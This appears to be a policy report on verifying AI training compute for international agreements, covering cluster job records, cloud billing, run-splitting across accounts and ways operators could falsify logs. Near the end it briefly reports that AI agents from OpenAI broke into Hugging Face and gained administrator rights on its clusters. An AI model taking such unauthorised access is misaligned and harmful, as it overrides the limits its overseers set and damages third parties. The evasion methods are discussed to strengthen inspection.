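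| Meta's RSC-1 and RSC-2 | 24,000 A100s | 11 months, 2023–24 | 66% and 52% to jobs with 256 or more GPUs | 60% completed and 24% failed on RSC-1 |
| SAKURAONE | 800 H100s | Early 2025 | 73% to jobs on 17 or more machines, which made up 3.3% of jobs | 17% failed; cancelled jobs held 73.5% of GPU time |

In all three, a small number of large jobs took most of the machine time, so an inspector with limited time can cover most of it by reading a small share of the records. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, and the 640 or so pretraining jobs accounted for 94 percent of the GPU time. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.) Evaluation jobs, which test a model's abilities, made up 93 percent of the jobs but used less than one percent of the GPU time.

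The jobs were also short. The median GPU job at Acme lasted two minutes, and fewer than five percent ran for more than a day. Even pretraining jobs were mostly brief, because they kept failing. An inspector who searched Acme's records for jobs lasting several weeks would have found few, although the laboratory was training models with more than 100 billion parameters at the time.

A job's final state is a poor guide to whether it did significant training. Hardware faults affected only 0.2 percent of jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of the GPU time. On SAKURAONE, users typically set a generous maximum number of steps and cancelled the job once the model had stopped improving. Filtering the records for COMPLETED jobs would therefore exclude most of the real training.

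GPUs can also be allocated for hours without computing anything. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed 40 million records from a trace that Alibaba released in 2026. In 52.7 percent of them, the job received its GPUs but never became ready to run, meaning it never finished downloading its container image, starting the container and preparing the software. Multiplying those GPU-hours by a standard utilization would count training that never took place. Telemetry can correct this, since a chip whose job never started shows almost no activity.

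Acme and Meta's research clusters are now dated and small by current standards. Kokolis and colleagues studied 150 million A100 GPU-hours from two Meta clusters over 11 months, which come to roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The example site could do the same amount of computation in about 20 days, and it is less than a single training run at the 10^26 threshold requires.

Recovery has also changed, which affects what the records look like. Kokolis and colleagues describe hourly checkpoints as typical for their larger jobs. At their failure rate, a run on 50,000 accelerators would hit a fault about every 35 minutes. With hourly checkpoints, each fault would erase half an hour of work on average, and restarting would take at least another five minutes, so the run would barely advance. Runs of that size need to save more often and restart faster. At ByteDance, the system removed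 faulty machines and restarted training automatically in 73 percent of incidents in one production run and 57 percent in another, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips, describes software that tracks a training session separately from the containers it runs in, so the session continues when a container fails.

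A modern training run with a thousand faults could leave a thousand job records or only a few, depending on whether the scheduler or other software handles the restarts. An inspector needs to know which arrangement a site uses before interpreting the number of records.

### Telling training from inference

Researchers who study job traces classify jobs largely by their labels. The Acme study used the department that ran each job and details such as the job's name. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) applied keyword rules to an academic cluster's job records to separate training, batch inference, serving and other jobs. These methods work because the users had no reason to mislabel their jobs. Users choose the job names, and Slurm does not check them against what the program does, so under an agreement a job name would be no more reliable than the declaration it is supposed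 to support.

A job's size and duration can suggest that its name is misleading. Evaluation jobs at Acme typically used fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100. If a job called "eval" used 1,024 accelerators for three weeks, the inspector would have good reason to ask for its logs. Debugging jobs are harder to judge because at Acme they came in nearly every size.

The most important comparison for an agreement is between training and serving customers, but Acme cannot be used to make it because the laboratory served its models from a separate cluster. Serving a popular model may occupy thousands of accelerators for months, which can look much like a long training run in a list of jobs. Power readings may distinguish the two better than job records do.

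Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the second stage of training at Anthropic, after pretraining, when models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts, which engineers call rollouts, is inference. It can run in the same job as the weight updates or in separate jobs on other machines.

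Suppose 100 accelerators at the example site spend 40 days on reinforcement learning, with 70 producing rollouts and 30 updating the weights. At the usual rate, they perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban this run, because it sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (the training that follows pretraining). The weight updates alone use 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under that limit. If the rollouts ran as separate jobs, accurately labelled "inference", a total that counted only the jobs labelled as training would be too low.

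*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power. Each company would log every workload with its user, chip type and GPU-hours, and for some kinds of work also the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training. Rollouts would be logged under "internal inference", but the company would count inference done to improve its models as capabilities research. The company would also report separately the share of customer traffic it later trains on, since the same GPU-hour can serve a customer and produce training data. Slurm and Kubernetes have no standard fields for these distinctions, so someone at the company would have to supply the information and the auditor would need a way to check it.

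### Runs below the threshold

Even a perfect estimate of training compute is of little use if the inspector compares it with a poorly chosen threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training. McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

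McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. backslashN considers the news very bad for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. For example, if Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut that to about a third, a developer would still need around 10^26 FLOP to match it.

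A lower threshold makes the inspector's job harder. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million GPU-hours at the example site, or 10,000 accelerators for 29 days. In a year the site could complete 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP, 126 of 10^25, or about 1,260 of 10^24, the draft treaty's limit. The size below which an inspector can safely ignore a run falls in proportion to the threshold. For the 10^24 limit it is about 139,000 GPU-hours, which 1,000 accelerators use in under six days.

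## Customer accounts and billing in shared cloud facilities

Cloud providers often rent a tenant a block of accelerators and leave the tenant to install its own scheduler. The tenant then holds the job records, while the provider holds a reservation and a bill. An inspector who doubts what the tenant reports must rely on the provider's commercial records. Providers keep these to charge customers, so they describe computation poorly. However, banks and customers hold copies of some of them, whereas nobody outside the cluster normally has a copy of the job records in a Slurm database.

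### What the provider can see

How much a provider sees depends on what it rents out. The table describes ordinary commercial practice, which individual contracts can change.

| Rental | What the provider normally holds | What the tenant normally holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal cluster (whole physical machines) | Which machines the tenant had, and when; power, temperature and network traffic | Operating system, scheduler, job records, program logs |
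| Virtual machines (software-defined computers on the provider's servers) | Start, stop, size and physical location of each virtual machine; network traffic | Everything inside the virtual machine, including any scheduler |
| Managed training service (the provider runs jobs for the tenant) | A job record with the container image, accelerators, times and outcome; often the program's printed output | Source code, original data, the finished model |
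| Model access by API (the tenant's software sends requests to a model that someone else runs) | Account, time and number of tokens for each request; sometimes the text | Its own copy of the requests and answers |

The provider sees the least in a bare-metal rental, a natural choice for a large training run because the developer controls the scheduler and network settings. The provider can usually still read each server's power draw and temperature through a management controller, a small separate computer that runs independently of the tenant's operating system. Those readings show that the machines were busy but not what they were doing. The provider sees only slightly more with virtual machines. For AI work, it usually assigns whole accelerators to one virtual machine, which prevents its monitoring software from reading their activity in the normal way. Some services sold as "managed"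 only set up the cluster and replace broken machines, so an inspector should ask who runs the scheduler rather than rely on the product's name.

There can also be several layers of rental. A company that sells access to a model may rent its accelerators from a cloud provider, which may rent the building from a landlord who sees little more than electricity use and door logs. The cloud provider's records then show only the model company, whose own records show thousands of customers. If those customers can train the model further through the API, the model company's records contain the model and the number of tokens, which is enough to calculate the computation used, while the cloud provider's records contain neither.

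Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that providers already have most of the information needed to tell what type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it has used. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. To check finer details, such as the type of training data or whether a developer ran a particular test on a model, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues analyze what should be feasible but did not test it on a working cloud, and they list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. For a bare-metal tenant, the basic technical data consist of power, temperature and network traffic, so their claim depends on how much a provider can infer from those measurements.

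### What each commercial record adds

The scheduler's records list the researcher in the earlier example as "mkeller" and charge her work to "pretraining". The provider's identity checks, which banks and cloud companies call "know your customer" (KYC), link the customer account to a registered company and sometimes to the people who own it. The contract gives the price, the term and the name of whoever signed it. The capacity reservation gives the dates, the number of accelerators and whether a fast network connects them. A customer that pays extra for 1,000 accelerators on one fast network is more likely to be training a model than one that rents the same number spread across several regions, although serving a very large model also needs fast links.

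Metered usage and invoices show how many GPU-hours a tenant was billed for. Suppose a tenant has 1,000 of the example site's accelerators for all of April. The invoice covers 720,000 GPU-hours, but the tenant's job records add up to only 300,000. The tenant could have used the missing 420,000 GPU-hours to perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or the machines could have been idle, since providers charge for reserved capacity whether or not the tenant uses it. The invoice therefore limits how much computation the tenant could have done on those machines, but it is almost no help in establishing the minimum.

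Support tickets are less systematic but can be more revealing. A tenant whose job keeps crashing will often send the provider an error message that names the training software, the number of machines and the time of the crash. An inspector can compare the message with a declaration that the same machines were answering customers' queries. The provider also logs when people sign in to manage an account and from which internet addresses. These logs help show who actually ran a rental when the name on the contract is unfamiliar.

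Payments are the hardest of these records for the provider to alter alone. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the April rental costs $1.8 million. The provider could delete the contract, the invoice and the entry in its own ledger, but its bank, the tenant and the tenant's bank would still have records of the payment. Financial auditors rely on such outside records. Under ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, they write to banks and customers directly and control the correspondence so that the company under audit can't intercept it. An inspector could do the same for a selection of accounts if the agreement obliges banks and tenants to answer.

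Payment records also have limits. Bank records show that money moved but not what it bought, and a complicit tenant can describe the transfer as consulting fees. Large customers often commit to a fixed sum over several years, so their payments stay the same however much training they do in a given month. When an AI company uses its own data center, there may be no outside payment at all. Heim and colleagues want such companies to face the same duties as any other compute provider, so that none can avoid them by labelling its use "internal". That would be fair, but it would not create a bank record. Bank records are also less useful as a check on the data center's own records in a country where the state controls both the data center and the bank.

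### One run, three accounts

Commercial records matter most when a developer splits a training run among several customer names. Suppose a developer wants to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,000 accelerators for 60 days. The run would use about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The developer splits it into three 20-day legs, with each later leg starting from the previous leg's checkpoint. Each leg uses 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft treaty would permit with approval, so three apparently unrelated customers each apply to train a modest model.

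| | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Leg 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Example site | Example site, through a reseller | A second provider |
| Customer on the account | Alder Analytics | The reseller | Birch Robotics |
| Dates | April 1–20 | April 21–May 10 | May 11–30 |
| GPU-hours billed | 480,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Source of the money | Alder Analytics | Cedar Holdings, by way of the reseller | Cedar Holdings |
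| Administrator's address | 203.0.113.18 | 203.0.113.18 | Hidden behind a commercial relay |
| Data sent out on the last day | 1.4 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes | 0.2 terabytes |

The provider at the example site could connect the first two legs on its own, because the same address managed both accounts. It could not connect the third, which is linked to the second through Cedar Holdings, because only the reseller and the banks know that Cedar paid for the second. No single company has enough information to reconstruct the run, so the inspector needs access to both providers and to the reseller's books.

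The last row is a clue that takes more effort to remove. A checkpoint for this model takes up around 1.4 terabytes, at roughly 14 bytes per parameter. The finished model needs only the weights, at two bytes each. Many providers charge for data that leaves their network, so with those providers the transfers appear on the invoice. Other customers on a busy cloud will be moving files of the same size every day, so a 1.4-terabyte transfer should be used only to support an existing suspicion.

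A careful developer would hide all three login addresses and use three unconnected payers. It would still have to obtain the money and move the checkpoint, perhaps by having someone carry it on a disk, and each leg of the training run would still begin about when the previous one ended. Innocent customers can produce some of the same matches. For example, one investment fund may pay the bills of ten AI start-ups that share an office and its internet address. The inspector can use the commercial records to choose which tenants to question, but needs the checkpoint steps in the tenants' own logs to establish whether they were continuing the same run.

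The legs could also run at the same time in different buildings. The sites would then have to exchange data throughout the run, which leaves more evidence in network records than in bills.

### Providers as record-keepers

Heim and colleagues made an early and detailed case for giving cloud providers a formal part in AI regulation. They propose that providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. They compare these duties to those of banks, which must identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines, which must check passengers. Record-keeping would help governments follow the development of AI, connect computing accounts to real companies, and work out who was responsible after an incident.

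In many cases the provider would keep the records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For large training runs, regulators might require the provider to report without being asked. This design assumes a national regulator backed by courts. International inspectors can't obtain a warrant, so an agreement would have to give them a right of access. Heim and colleagues recognize that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to a country with weaker oversight.

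The United States came close to requiring part of this in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American providers of rented computing infrastructure verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they maintain it. The proposal was based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, listed records that providers should keep, including each customer's source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. The second, from October 2023, added a duty to report when foreign customers train highly capable models.

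The proposal dealt with resellers, the weak point in the example above. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, American providers could work only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification program, and would have to give the government a copy of that program within ten days of a request. The copy would contain the reseller's procedures, so the government could not learn from it that Cedar Holdings had paid for the second leg. The law firm Kelley Drye (2024) noted that the proposal would leave a larger gap by not covering foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a customer could avoid the rules by renting from one.

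Providers objected to some of the reporting burden. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models when deciding what to report. Providers that rent out bare-metal servers have reason to want this because, as the table of rentals shows, they cannot see the customer's model. But a certification is still the customer's own declaration, so it gives an inspector no independent evidence.

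AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the newer of the two orders in January 2025.

The current American rules come from export control. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, held in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a license to knowingly provide advanced chips to a data center that will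 provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a license. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The chips at the example site, at 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, score

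1,000 × 16 = 16,000 each, and 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 accelerators.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as one, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading one customer over several connected buildings. But two rentals of 500 accelerators at unconnected providers would each fall below the threshold. Because the threshold measures capacity rather than total computation, a tenant with 700 accelerators also stays under it indefinitely, and could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 41 days.

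The rule's customer due diligence requirement matters most for record-keeping. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries. These investigations should produce ownership files that could connect Alder, Birch and Cedar. The rule also amends Part 762, the general record-keeping part of the export regulations, which has long required the parties to a controlled transaction to keep commercial papers (contracts, correspondence and financial records) for five years. An export officer mainly needs to know who the customer is and how much capacity it can access, and a list of the customer's jobs would not establish either.

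To rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, a provider needs some evidence of what the tenant runs. Invoices and ownership files don't provide it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, sets conditions on selling certain chips to China. One condition requires exporters to give the Bureau lists of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expand the Bureau's power over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.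 These measures serve American export policy and give international inspectors no access.

### Other customers' secrets

The main objection to opening a cloud provider's records is that they expose customers who have nothing to do with the suspected violation. One day's records from a shared site might cover a hospital, a bank, a defense contractor and two rival AI companies. Even without seeing any code or data, a competitor could work out from a list of job sizes and dates when a company began training its next model. Governments that rent capacity abroad would likewise worry about what foreign inspectors could learn.

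Heim and colleagues point out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals and puts fewer constraints on data about companies. But job records contain usernames, and access logs contain addresses that may identify a person, so the regulation would still cover some of the material. Contracts can also limit what inspectors see. Some API customers pay for a promise that the provider will not retain their requests, and a provider that keeps this promise cannot show those requests to an inspector. An agreement would have to override such clauses or, more modestly, require providers to keep the account, time and token count for each request while deleting the text.

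Heim and colleagues reply that oversight would reach only a few large companies, with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is true at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where 69 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each cost about $174 million, but not under the draft treaty, whose thresholds are much lower. A run at the treaty's 10^24 limit costs about $1.7 million, and one at 10^22, where the duty to seek approval begins, costs about $17,000. Many universities and small companies spend that much. Lowering the threshold therefore means inspectors have to see more bystanders' records, which strengthens the confidentiality objection.

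Redaction helps if the provider replaces each customer's name with a consistent code, so the inspector can still follow each customer from month to month. It works badly for the biggest tenants, because people in the industry can guess who rents 50,000 accelerators. Redaction also removes the names and payment details that an inspector would use to link the parts of a split run. Providers could solve this by using an agreed method and a shared secret key to compute each code from the customer's ultimate owner or paying bank account. The same payer would then have the same code at every provider, and the inspector would learn the name only after finding a suspicious match.

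The provider could hide more by reporting each large customer separately and combining the rest into a single total. In the published cluster traces, a few large jobs took most of the GPU time, so an inspector might lose little information without separate records for small customers. If the cut-off were 6,900 GPU-hours, or about 10^22 FLOP, a developer would need roughly 100 accounts to hide a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit among the small customers. Setting up that many false companies would be difficult, though perhaps feasible for a government.

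In an on-site review, the inspector reads the full records at the provider's premises and takes away only agreed notes. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, as long as the information stays available for them to examine again. For a single cloud, on-site review is probably the best compromise, because nobody has to redact the records before the inspector sees them. A run split between two providers is harder to check, because the inspector needs notes from the first provider to compare with the second provider's records. Those notes would have to include at least the payer codes, dates and GPU-hours of the larger accounts.

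## How records can be falsified or deleted

Even when an inspector reads unredacted records on the premises, they are files that the operator can change. An administrator with the password to Slurm's accounting database can edit or delete job entries, and one with full rights on a machine can do the same to its text logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the inspector's task as two checks: that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence, and that the operator's claims are consistent. Ordinary job records fail the first check unless the site has added cryptographic protection, so the inspector depends on the second.

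To pass a consistency check, a forger has to make every surviving record of a job agree with the false one, and everyone who knows the truth has to keep quiet. No AI inspections have taken place, so this section is mostly inferred from how clusters produce their records.

Suppose the operator of the example site trained a model on 1,000 accelerators, which fill 125 machines, for all 30 days of September. The run used 720,000 GPU-hours, or just over 10^24 FLOP, enough that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban it. To hide the run, the operator could misdescribe the job, keep it out of the records, delete its entry, change the figures, or replace the whole month's records with invented ones.

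### A false description

The operator can leave every log entry unchanged and falsely declare that a job served a customer's chatbot. The recorded machines, dates and GPU-hours are accurate, so they match the telemetry. Few people have to take part, perhaps only the managers who write and approve the declaration. The researchers know what they ran but may never see it.

Claiming that a training job was a chatbot service conflicts with records of what the program did. A chatbot service has customers, requests and usually invoices, while a training job uses a container image with training software and regularly writes large checkpoints. When one machine breaks, a training job normally stops on all 125 machines and restarts from a checkpoint, whereas most of a chatbot service keeps running. At the failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues measured for jobs of 1,024 GPUs, the September run would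 have stopped about 90 times.

Some honest jobs look similar. A company may run inference in bulk to produce data for its own use, with no customers or invoices, and users often copy an old script without changing the job's name. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared purpose makes sense for the organization. Their example is a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The September run would cost only $1.8 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and an unusual project of that size is much easier to believe.

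### Work outside the scheduler

The operator can also list the 125 machines as out of service and run the training program without the scheduler, so that the job never appears in the scheduler's records. The cluster's administrators have to take part, along with the researchers. Technicians will probably notice that the machines are hot. The outage records, telemetry, login records and image registry have to be consistent with the claim that the machines were idle.

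Repair tickets may contradict that story, since some of the run's 90 or so faults would require a technician to replace a part. The tickets are not proof, because idle machines also break, and technicians test repaired machines at full load without creating a job entry. But these tests usually take hours or days and would not normally occupy 125 machines for a month.

### A deleted entry

One database administrator may be enough to delete the job's entry. Removing the other traces takes more people, because the controller's log, the logs on 125 machines and the backups may belong to different teams. The account's separate usage total for September could still include the job's 720,000 GPU-hours.

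Job numbers are another clue, because Slurm normally assigns them in order. If jobs 481206 and 481208 exist, the inspector can ask what happened to 481207. But gaps are also common in records that nobody has tampered with. A user can submit hundreds of similar tasks as a "job array", and Slurm normally lists them under the array's number instead of their own. Messages lost during a database outage also leave gaps. A routine purge removes everything before a certain date, so a single missing job is more suspicious than a missing year of records.

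A backup made before the deletion would still contain the entry, so the inspector can compare an October backup with the current database and list every job that differs. Some differences will have legitimate causes. Jobs that were running at the time of the backup have since ended, and Slurm has a standard repair command for jobs that a crash left marked as running. That command closes the entry and can set its end time equal to its start time, so a job that ran for days appears to have lasted no time. If the administrator gives this explanation, the controller's log should show a crash at about the right time.

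### Altered times and quantities

An administrator could change the entry from 1,000 accelerators to 100, which would cut the apparent computation to about 10^23 FLOP, which the draft treaty allows with approval. The entry would then list 125 machines but only 100 accelerators, and the other 900 accelerators would appear idle for a month without explanation. If the administrator also shortened the list of machines, the logs on the machines removed from it would still show the job.

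Changing a job's dates can create mismatched timestamps. The controller and the compute machines each record times from their own clocks, which software normally keeps within a fraction of a second of each other. If the database lists September 4 as the end of the job but the machines logged their end-of-job scripts on September 30, one of the records is wrong. A faulty clock, or a log in local time next to one in universal time, can also cause a mismatch. Those errors shift every event in the log, often by a whole number of hours, while an edited entry affects only one job.

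Quantities can also be wrong for honest reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for five runs at the draft treaty's limit. The inspector can ask for the training settings, which should show whether the software repeated calculations.

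### An invented month

Replacing all of one month's records would require the cooperation of the administrators of nearly every system and, in a commercial facility, the finance staff and some tenants. Software could generate job entries, machine logs and telemetry that agree with each other, so agreement among the operator's own records is weaker evidence than it seems. A forger has less control over records that outsiders hold, such as a manufacturer's list of returned chips.

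Invented records may also be too tidy. Real clusters such as Acme's are full of short and failed jobs, so a history of long jobs that nearly all succeed would look odd. If the forger reused genuine records from an earlier month, the inspector might find jobs under the name of someone who had left the company, or on a machine that was away for repair. These signs can have innocent explanations too, since automated tests repeat the same jobs every night and teams sometimes keep using a former colleague's account.

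The closest recent parallel involves AI hardware rather than logs. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice charged three people, including a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, over servers allegedly sent to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. According to Fortune (2026), the defendants allegedly arranged for thousands of replica servers to be placed in a warehouse to deceive government auditors. An official quoted in an earlier Fortune article (2026) also alleged false documents. Fox News reported that, according to officials, surveillance video showed the defendants preparing the replicas. If the allegations are true, the defendants made the documents match the warehouse but did not stop a camera from recording their preparations.

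### How many people have to keep quiet

Each accomplice could talk to the inspectors. For undeclared work on a known cluster, Baker and colleagues count as accomplices the researchers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, the engineers who defeated any technical checks, and the staff who manage the cluster. Their list for false declarations leaves out the cluster staff, so a false declaration is probably the easiest lie to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims. The researchers behind the September run could then discover that the company had declared it as a chatbot service.

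Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit data center staff. But a run near the 10^24 limit needs a much smaller team, and automation could shrink teams further. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy measures and a small organization as ways to evade whistleblowers.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) examined notable whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Over 90 percent were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those were mid-level employees or executives. Falsifying a cluster's records would require help from the same kinds of people. However, the study sampled only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others in the same position stayed silent.

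### Three settings

The difficulty of a forgery also depends on who controls the logs and who else has evidence.

| Setting | Who can change the job records | Who else holds evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own cluster | The company's administrators | Equipment makers, repair contractors, the electricity supplier |
| A tenant deceives its cloud provider | The tenant, inside its rented machines | The provider, which has reservations, bills and power readings; the tenant's bank |
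| A provider colludes with a tenant or a state | The provider and the tenant together | Other tenants, banks and equipment makers, unless the state controls them |

A company with its own cluster can use all five methods without outside help, and it has no tenants whose records could contradict its own. A tenant can misdescribe its work to the provider or invent a job history on its rented machines. But it cannot change the provider's bill, which still shows the maximum number of GPU-hours it could have used.

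At least one tenant has deceived cloud companies on this scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes a man who defrauded two well-known providers of more than $3.5 million in computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency. At $2.50 per GPU-hour and the example site's computing rate, that sum would buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit.

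If the provider colludes, it can change the bill and the power readings as well. A state could also pressure the bank and the electricity supplier, which would leave foreign customers and equipment makers as the main independent sources of evidence.

Honest tenants make it harder for a provider to falsify records at a shared facility. If the provider falsely claims that a hospital group rented the 125 machines in September, the group's own invoices can show that it did not, and the group has no obvious reason to lie for the provider. But the provider can also hide work among the tenants' accounts. If it spread the September run across 50 accounts, it would add 14,400 GPU-hours to each, the equivalent of 20 accelerators for the month. The provider would not bill the tenants for those hours, so the inspector would have to compare the provider's records with the tenants' copies to find the additions.

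### Security tests of AI clouds

Tenants' records are independent of one another only if the provider keeps the tenants' systems apart, and some providers do this badly. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The paper is about "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators. The testers used only flaws that were already public, some of which had been public for more than three years.

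One provider's monitoring dashboard separated tenants' data only in its display. The access key behind it gave read access to logs and measurements for every tenant, including banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data showed how busy each tenant's accelerators were, the names of Slurm projects, and the customers of resellers. On another provider's cluster, a misconfigured network let testers list 532 machine names and connections, some of them belonging to other customers.

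Some flaws gave the testers control as well as information. At several providers, they broke out of a container and gained full rights on the virtual machine that hosted it. At one, they ran their own code in another tenant's environment, using a second account they had set up for the purpose. Nanos and colleagues report that the providers fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they were fixing them.

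These examples come from individual providers, so they do not show how common each flaw is, and none of the reported tests involved changing job records. Still, weak separation between tenants likely makes logs less trustworthy, because anyone who can run code with full rights in another tenant's environment could probably edit the logs there. An intruder might then falsify entries without the operator or the affected tenant knowing, and a dishonest operator could blame an intruder for its own forgery.

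That excuse would be plausible. Nanos and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents gained administrator rights on several of its clusters about two days before the company contained the attack. An inspector at a shared site should therefore test how well the site separates its tenants before treating two tenants' records as independent.

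According to Nanos and colleagues, the largest AI developers rent whole physical machines and generally give the provider read-only access. This protects their logs from other tenants, but not from the developers themselves.

### North Korea's plutonium records

In 1992 nuclear inspectors used their own measurements to show that a North Korean declaration was false. That May, in its first report to the IAEA on its nuclear material, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, as Albright recounts in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994). Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste, and the insides of the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified material.

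Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Separation removes almost all the americium from the plutonium, so the amount that has built up since indicates when the separation took place. The samples from the cabinets pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea presented, although both should have come from the same fuel. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993).

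North Korea said the mismatches arose because waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and because the IAEA had not properly allowed for variations in how the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations could account for a few of the mismatches, but not for the measurements from the cabinets. North Korea produced few operating records to support its account. Blix told the Council that errors in such reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up.

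The samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, describes why inspectors could not find out. American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had camouflaged. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors examine them. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from the fuel.

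A false job record could be exposed in the same way. A job entry has to match the machine logs and checkpoints from the same run, just as the plutonium had to match the waste from the process that produced both. In either case, a mismatch can show that a declaration is false without revealing the size of the violation, and the operator may be able to destroy the evidence needed to determine it.

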